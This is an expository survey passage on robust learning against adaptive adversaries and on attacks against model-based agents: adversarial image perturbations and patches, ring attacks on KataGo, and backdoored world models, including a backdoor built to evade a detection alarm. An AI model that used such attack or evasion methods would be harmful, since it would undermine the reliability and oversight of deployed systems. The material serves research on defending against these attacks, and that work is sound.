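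No learner can keep average policy regret close to zero against every opponent. If the saboteur bases all later travel times on the robot's first trip, the robot can't undo that choice, whatever it learns afterwards. Learning is possible if the opponent's memory is limited. The roadworks depend only on the previous day, so the robot can test each route for ten days in a row. Ten days on the road after a bridge crossing take 35 + 9 × 20 = 215 minutes. Ten days on the bridge after a road trip take 10 + 9 × 25 = 235 minutes, so the road is better. If the robot switched routes every day, the bridge would look better. But testing in blocks slows learning, so an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T has a policy regret that grows as T^(2/3).

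Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can conflict. Against the first saboteur, a robot that always takes the road has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 10 minutes per trip. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to multi-step tasks with incomplete observations, where the opponent responds to a limited number of the learner's recent policies.

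*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent who always responds to the learner's current policy in the way that is worst for the learner. The best fixed policy is then the one with the best worst case, so the benchmark for policy regret is the maximin value. For the robot, that value is a 20-minute trip by road.

### Hypotheses that leave room for an adversary

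The maximin value depends on what the opponent can do, which the robot may not know at first. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that learns this from experience, extending *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024).

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis M gives a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over the outcomes of each action a, rather than a single distribution. In each round the agent chooses an action, and nature then picks any distribution from that action's set. Nature can use the whole history and doesn't have to behave consistently. The agent sees the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The maximin value V(M) is the best expected reward the agent could guarantee in each round if it knew M. Regret over T rounds is T × V(M) minus the agent's expected total reward under the worst behaviour of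 nature that M allows. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which of them are true.

The robot might consider three hypotheses, under which the probability that the bridge is closed on any morning is at most 0.1, at most 0.3 or at most 1. The road takes 20 minutes under all three. The best average the robot can guarantee is 15 minutes under the first hypothesis, by taking the bridge, and 20 minutes under the other two, by taking the road. Only the third hypothesis allows for the saboteur who closes the bridge every time the robot tries to cross. Under that hypothesis, a robot that always takes the road has no regret, even if it never works out how the saboteur behaves.

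Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the regret bound applies to each of them. If the closure probability is always 0.05, all three hypotheses are true, so the robot has to do almost as well as the 15-minute guarantee and can't assume the worst and stay on the road.

A saboteur might leave the bridge open for 100 crossings so that the robot comes to rely on it, and then start closing it. Only the third hypothesis is then true, so the benchmark is 20 minutes per trip for the whole period. The first 100 crossings saved 1,000 minutes against that benchmark, enough to offset a loss of 40 minutes at each of 25 closures.

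### Trading reward for information

To learn which hypotheses are true, the robot sometimes has to take a route that looks worse. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how costly this is. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it for ordinary hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy adapted it to sets. Let M̂ be the agent's current forecast of what each action will lead to. In one version, the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimise the largest value, over all hypotheses M, of

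V(M) − forecast reward − γ × expected D²(M̂, M).

The first two terms give the agent's shortfall if M is true. The last term is a credit for information, and γ sets its value relative to reward. D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the closest distribution that M allows. For two closure probabilities p and q, it equals 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)). If M allows the forecast, the distance is zero and the agent gets no credit, because outcomes that match the forecast would give no evidence against M.

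Suppose the robot earns 1 for crossing an open bridge, 0 for trying a closed one and 0.8 for taking the road, which preserves the ratios between the time differences. The forecast closure probability is 0.3. The robot is considering two hypotheses. Under the first, the closure probability never exceeds 0.1, and under the second, it never exceeds 0.3. The highest expected reward the robot can guarantee is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. If it crosses with probability x, its expected reward under the forecast is 0.8 − 0.1x. This falls short of the first guarantee by 0.1 + 0.1x and of the second by 0.1x.

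Crossing also tests the first hypothesis, since D² between closure probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 is about 0.033. With γ = 10, the score for the first hypothesis is 0.1 + 0.1x − 0.33x. The second hypothesis is consistent with the forecast, so its score stays at 0.1x. The larger of the two scores is smallest when x is about 0.3, so the robot should cross on about 30% of trips. This gives a worst score of 0.03, compared with 0.1 if it never crosses.

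The forecasts come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the forecast keeps contradicting it, its bettor makes a profit on average. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so these contradictions have to stop. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the expected squared distances from the forecasts to a true hypothesis add up to at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2, over any number of rounds. At 0.033 per crossing, that allows about 370 crossings with the mistaken forecast of 0.3.

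A forecast can also satisfy a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the hypothesis allows any closure probability up to 0.3, a forecast of 0.1 satisfies it even when the actual probability stays at 0.25. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward.

If the coefficient shrinks as a power of the permitted forecasting error and the forecasts improve fast enough, average regret tends to zero. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve total regret of order T^c for any c < 1. The upper and lower bounds don't otherwise match. In one case, the best achievable regret could grow at any rate between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4).

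### How large the bound is

Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to robust Markov decision processes in which the agent has to learn the uncertainty sets while it acts. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, their total regret is of order

H√(S³AT).

An earlier bound, from research on learning in games, was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 steps, 5 states, 4 actions and a million episodes, the new bound is about 0.22 per episode and the earlier one is about 2.7.

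This comparison overstates the improvement because the bounds use different reward scales. The new bound assumes that the expected reward for a whole episode is at most 1. The earlier bound allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so up to 10 per episode. The table puts both on the new bound's scale.

| Episodes | New bound per episode | Earlier bound per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
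| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The new bound is lower only after about 300,000 episodes, since it grows faster with the number of states. Its advantage then keeps increasing.

Both bounds use the best guaranteed value as the benchmark. Appel and Kosoy avoid comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight because regret against that policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode. The guarantee also assumes each episode starts afresh, so it wouldn't help a robot that falls off the bridge on its first trip and can't make another.

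### What the hypotheses still have to get right

Set-valued hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption. At least one hypothesis still has to be true, but it can leave most of the environment unspecified. The robot doesn't need a model of the saboteur's plans if one of its hypotheses allows the bridge to be open or closed at any time.

Partial descriptions are especially useful when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a list. A strategy that learns well against everything on the list may not be on the list. If one player uses such a strategy, none of the other player's models describes it, but a partial description can still be true of it.

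But as with any uncertainty set, the guarantee disappears if every hypothesis is false. The designer could ensure that one is true by adding a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, but no policy can guarantee more than the lowest possible reward under that hypothesis, so every policy would have zero regret against it. A useful guarantee needs a hypothesis that is true and restrictive enough to rule out some bad outcomes.

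### Learning in a reasonable amount of time

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a similar √T bound for their reinforcement learning problem remains open. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm with such a bound for a simpler problem without states. In that problem, actions and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking an action to its average outcome. Nature can choose any average outcome that satisfies the equations. The equations must also meet a technical condition on how their solution set intersects the ball of outcomes.

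The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has found to be possible. It chooses an action with a good worst case, while allowing some weight for outcomes outside the ellipsoid. It repeats that action until the observed average gives enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, then enlarges the ellipsoid. This happens only about log T times. An earlier version repeated every action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient reduces the regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. GPT-6 Astra found this improvement using the authors' notes.

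Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes) or letting the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem where finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

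### A small infra-Bayesian agent

Kosoy and Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making with set-valued hypotheses, since 2020. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only very small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

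The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the value its plan would have had in them. For Ellsberg's urn, it would record what a yellow ball would have paid, so it would stick to its plan to bet on black.

One test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. Like the saboteur, the predictor responds to the agent's policy. The closed box holds 10 when filled and the second box holds 1, so leaving the second box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

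Another test used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed estimate of the risk. The table gives results for agents that always chose the action with the highest estimated value. Regret was measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

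| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses caused by a badly wrong prior, but did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When almost every world was safe, its caution raised median regret about a hundredfold. Its regret also grows linearly with the number of rounds, because an agent that avoids the higher-reward arm never learns whether that arm is safe.

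## How do adversarial inputs turn a good model into bad decisions?

The regret guarantees for learning agents assume that the agent sees the true outcome of each action. An attacker can break that assumption by changing the agent's observations in deployment. Attackers can also act inside the environment and lead the agent into situations it misjudges, or tamper with its model's training. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a model-based system into six stages, from observations to later updates, and list an attack on each. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't show that such a system is safe.

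### The worst input instead of the average one

Suppose the delivery robot misreads one in 10,000 camera images of a closed bridge as showing an open one. If these images come up by chance, the mistake adds an average of 40/10,000 = 0.004 minutes per closed morning. An attacker who can choose the image will show a misread one every time, and the robot will lose 40 minutes. Policy-induced shift can magnify an average error in the same way, but an attacker always looks for the model's mistakes, while a new policy targets them only if its planner exploits them.

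An attacker can easily find a mistake when there are many inputs to choose from. If an attacker can pick from 50,000 slightly different versions of an image, and the robot misreads each one independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one works is 99.3%. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 100,000 lowers that chance to 39%, but trying 500,000 versions raises it back to 99.3%. Real errors aren't independent, but an attacker who knows the network doesn't have to guess, because they can use its gradient to find which changes to the image will have the most effect.

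### When only the observation is false

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, credit the formal version of this threat to a 2020 paper by Huan Zhang and colleagues, which introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The environment is in state s, but the attacker shows the agent another state ν(s) from a set of permitted ones. The agent bases its action on what it sees, while the reward and the next state depend on the truth:

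V(s) = Σ π(a | ν(s)) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)],

where the first sum covers the actions and the second covers the next states. The attacker leaves P and r alone, so an exact environment model stays exact. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the opponent changes P and the agent sees the state correctly.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is an ordinary planning problem in which the attacker's actions are the false observations. Finding the best policy is harder, because each observation could now come from several states.

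The sign shows the robot whether the bridge is open, and the bridge is closed with probability 0.3. If the sign is accurate, a robot that trusts it averages 13 minutes. If an attacker has full control of the sign, the robot takes 60 minutes on closed mornings and 20 on open ones, an average of 32. The policy with the best worst case is to ignore the sign and take the road, which is 7 minutes slower per trip than trusting the sign when nobody tampers with it. An attacker who can falsify the sign only on a share t of mornings does the most harm by showing "open" when the bridge is closed, which adds 40t minutes to the average trip. Trusting the sign is still better if t is below 17.5%.

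False observations can harm the agent only by changing its actions. Suppose that no permitted observation changes the agent's action probabilities by more than β in total variation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the argument behind the tight simulation lemma then limits the loss of return to

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − β)/(1 − γ(1 − β)).

When γ is 0.99, this limit is 9.1 out of 100 for β = 0.001 and 50.3 for β = 0.01. If the attacker can reverse a deterministic choice, β is 1 and the limit is the whole return.

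### How a faint change reorders the plans

Suppose the robot's encoder reduces a camera image of 10,000 pixels to one number z, the log-odds that the bridge is closed. It multiplies each pixel by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. For a misty picture of the closed bridge, z is −0.5, so the robot puts the chance of closure at 38%. It expects the bridge to take 29 minutes and chooses the road.

An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers z. Each change lowers z by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −1.5. The robot then estimates an 18% chance that the bridge is closed and an expected time of 19 minutes by that route, so it chooses the bridge and loses 40 minutes. The planner ranked the routes correctly for the state it received.

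Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.01. The attacker's change therefore moves z about 100 times as far, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Many neural networks are close enough to linear over small changes for the same thing to happen. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor measure of an agent's resistance to attack.

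### Attacks on current agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with deliberate attacks on four Dreamer-type agents. The attacker knew every parameter of the network and could change each pixel by a limited amount. On ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, the agents earned 86% to 94% of the maximum score without interference. Averaged over a range of pixel limits, their scores fell to 60% to 82% under random noise, and to 30% to 42% under an attack that made the observed code disagree with the model's prediction.

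That attack was one of the weaker ones, doing the most damage in only four of 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks that lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32, and attacks that made its choice of action more random did so in 28. A trained Dreamer policy doesn't use the reward estimate to choose actions, so an image that lowers the estimate must also disturb the encoding of the image that the policy takes as input.

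Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attack on four of the tasks, with pixel limits of up to 0.12. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, that would be about 31 of 255 brightness levels. Under the same consistency attack, the four agents averaged 55% of the maximum score when every image was false, 73% when only the images in the first half of the run were false, and 80% when only those in the second half were. They averaged 94% when one image in four was false, so regular unaltered images largely corrected the agents' memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to that memory. But a robot that stumbles early also has more time left for the stumble to lower its score, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

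Testing an agent with weak attacks can make it look more robust than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore automated the search for strong attacks, starting from ones that had worked on similar tasks and refining them based on the results. Against DreamerV3, normalised reward loss reached 1.03 on 26 Atari games and 0.68 on 20 control tasks, compared with 0.45 and 0.35 for random search with the same number of trials. The method also found damaging attacks on DreamerV2, TD-MPC2 and IRIS, with losses between 0.40 and 0.62. The search could choose the size of the pixel change as well as the type of attack, so part of its advantage may come from larger changes.

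An attacker who can't alter the whole image might still be able to place something in view. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, tested a small fixed patch with a size ratio of 0.09 and a limit of 64 on the change to each pixel. They designed it to lower the predicted scores of the few best plans, because a planner's choice depends almost entirely on those. The table shows average returns and, for comparison, the loss from a random patch.

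| Agent and task | No patch | Designed patch | Loss from a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, cheetah run | 635 | 10 | 9% |
| TD-MPC2, walker walk | 951 | 73 | 2% |
| TD-MPC2, hopper hop | 304 | 0 | 51% |
| DreamerV3, cheetah run | 889 | 656 | none |
| DreamerV3, walker walk | 967 | 788 | none |
| DreamerV3, humanoid walk | 800 | 232 | 3% |
| DreamerV3, dog run | 369 | 330 | none |

TD-MPC2 compares plans each time it acts, while DreamerV3 uses a trained policy. An attack on the ranking of plans should therefore hurt TD-MPC2 more. It did on both tasks the agents shared, although other differences between the agents could also explain this. On four Atari games, a random patch reduced DreamerV3's performance almost as much as a patch designed for the attack. These results show that DreamerV3 is fragile, but they are poor evidence that the attack works by changing how plans are ranked.

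### An opponent who only makes legal moves

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo searches with the exact rules, so it doesn't have to learn what a move does to the board, and its transition model has no error. Its neural network has learned to suggest moves with one output and to estimate the chance of winning from a position with another. The search uses these estimates to score the positions at which it stops.

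Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed version of KataGo from 2022. This adversary could query KataGo's network during training but couldn't read its parameters, and in the games it could only place stones or pass. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

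The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

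More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The search correctly represents every position it reaches, but it can't follow every line of play to the end, and it relies on the faulty estimate where it stops.

Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability, which measures how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy than it would against perfect play. A trained adversary gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better adversary may exist. Stopping every known adversary therefore doesn't prove that a defence is safe. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A hand-written rule about passing stopped it in all 1,000 test games, but the same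 training method then produced the ring attack.

### Training against known attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but researchers kept training new ones. The table shows later results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

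| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries differ in how long they trained, so the figures don't form a clean trend. But the last network had trained on positions from the attacks on its predecessor, and an adversary still beat it in most games with a larger version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps but worked less well against deeper search.

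Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. A fresh attacker won 81% of games against the same defender at 512 steps. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and had no access to the intermediate versions. The successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a human would find them no harder to stop than the original.

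Changing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness either. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a program built on a vision transformer also lost to the original ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to judge such rings correctly. In offline-learning terms, its training data lack coverage of the positions the adversary creates.

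The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether KataGo's 2026 versions have the same weakness. Its ordinary strength is easier to judge. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that in July 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone head start. That result is weak evidence about adversarial robustness, because a player with a head start can win without KataGo making a blunder of this kind.

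Adversarial training makes attacks harder. After KataGo was trained on ring positions, Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each extra percentage point of wins. They think that much more of this training might make attacks require more computing power than an attacker can get, but no theorem supports this, and nine rounds of training weren't enough.

### A model that fails on cue

An attacker with access to the training data can create a weakness instead of searching for one. If the model estimates the probability of closure by counting records, an attacker who can alter at most 5% of the robot's log can shift the estimate by at most 0.05, and adding 2.5 minutes to the bridge's predicted time compensates for that shift. But a neural network learns separate responses to different patterns. If a yellow sticker appears on the barrier in only 1 record in 1,000, an attacker who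 controls those records determines what the network learns about stickers.

A backdoor is a weakness of this kind that stays inactive until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in environment models that a developer downloads already trained. The attacker controls only the training of the released model. The developer then uses clean data to train a policy inside the model, or plans with the model directly, and never sees the trigger. The table gives returns for the trained policies and success rates for the planners.

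| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Policy, cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 |
| Policy, quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Policy, walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 |
| Planner, Reacher | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| Planner, TwoRoom | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| Planner, Push-T | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Planner, Cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |

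The same trigger hardly affected clean models (the walker's return was 940 with and without it), so the image change alone doesn't explain the collapse. Control returned to normal when the trigger disappeared. The walker-run row is especially worrying for anyone who reuses models, because the attacker had prepared the backdoor for walking but the developer trained the policy to run.

The quadruped lost a quarter of its return even without the trigger. A careful developer might notice this, but only with a clean model for comparison. On standard checks of prediction quality, three of the four backdoored models fell within the normal range for clean ones. Testing on more data doesn't help if none of it contains the trigger.

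Retraining on clean data involved a trade-off between removing the trigger's effect and preserving ordinary performance. After moderate retraining, the walker scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. Much more aggressive retraining removed the difference but left both scores at only about 650 to 670. With little clean data, the same aggressive retraining almost completely destroyed ordinary performance.

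### Filters and alarms

A designer can clean the model's inputs instead of changing the model. Zhang and colleagues tried compressing the images, filtering them and adding noise. Compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost return when the attacker ignored the defence, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account. Filtering helped a robot arm slide a plate but helped least with balancing a pole, perhaps because it blurs the thin pole the agent has to watch. Duan and colleagues also found that standard filters weakened their patch without stopping it.

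An alarm can instead flag suspicious inputs. Riaño and colleagues tested one that blends each new image with several ordinary ones and checks whether the agent's response changes. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, the response tends to stay the same because the trigger survives the blending. The alarm scored 1.00 for a visible patch but 0.72 for a faint pattern across the image, on the scale that Tian and colleagues used for spotting failing plans (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Checking the encoder's output instead of the action raised the score for the faint pattern to 1.00. But when Riaño and colleagues built a backdoor to evade this alarm, the score fell to 0.49, and the trigger still controlled the agent in 96% of episodes.

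Even an accurate alarm can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the alarm catches all of them but also goes off for 1% of clean images. Then only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The delivery robot could respond to every alarm by taking the road, which would add 10 minutes to the trip whenever the bridge was open. A walking robot has no such fallback, because it has to move its legs in some way at every step.

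### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for image classifiers, comes with a proof. The agent makes many copies of an observation, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that most copies recommend. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies recommend the road. If an attacker shifts the image by a Euclidean distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap heavily. The share that recommends the road can't fall below

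Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The robot therefore keeps to the road whenever d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), whatever method the attacker uses. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

The robot has to estimate p from a sample. If the recommendation is the road for all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which protects the robot up to a distance of 2.46σ. If it is the road for all of 10,000 copies, the distance rises only to 3.2σ.

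Attacks that change every pixel can easily exceed that distance. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Changing each by 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.04 × √12,288, or about 4.4. Guaranteeing the decision against that change with 1,000 copies would require a σ of 1.8, and noise that strong would hide the bridge completely. With a more tolerable σ of 0.25, the guarantee covers a change of only about 1.4 brightness levels in every number.

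The guarantee is weaker over long tasks. If each of 1,000 decisions has a certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, one certificate will be wrong on average. An agent that remembers earlier images also needs protection for its whole history, and equal changes to 100 images move that history ten times as far, in Euclidean distance, as the same change to one image. If every certificate holds, the attack changes no action and does no harm. But a certificate shows only that the attack can't change the action, and the action may be wrong without any attack. A robot that classifies every image of a bridge as open would have a perfect certificate even when the bridge is closed.

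### Several sensors, one weakness

Redundant sensing relies on the attacker controlling only some of the agent's sensors. If 2k + 1 sensors measure the same quantity and an attacker controls at most k of them, the median reading lies within the range of the uncorrupted ones. This is because the k + 1 readings at or below the median include at least one uncorrupted reading, and so do the k + 1 at or above it. The robot can likewise take a majority vote among a sign, a camera and a traffic report, so that an attack on one source can't change an answer on which the other two agree.

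Running three networks on the same camera doesn't provide this protection. Zhang and colleagues made false images for one agent and showed them to three others on a task where an arm reaches for a target. With images made for Dreamer-InfoNCE, the other agents scored about 76% below the maximum. In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo also beat two other superhuman programs without further training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used ring attacks to beat several more.

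WISER's rule of trusting the least surprising combination of sensors worked well against faults, but it could fail against a deliberate attack, because an attacker could make one sensor report exactly what the model predicts. If the robot's model was trained before the repairs, it predicts an open bridge, so one false "open" reading could override two correct readings that the bridge is closed. A majority vote would follow the two correct readings and send the robot by road.
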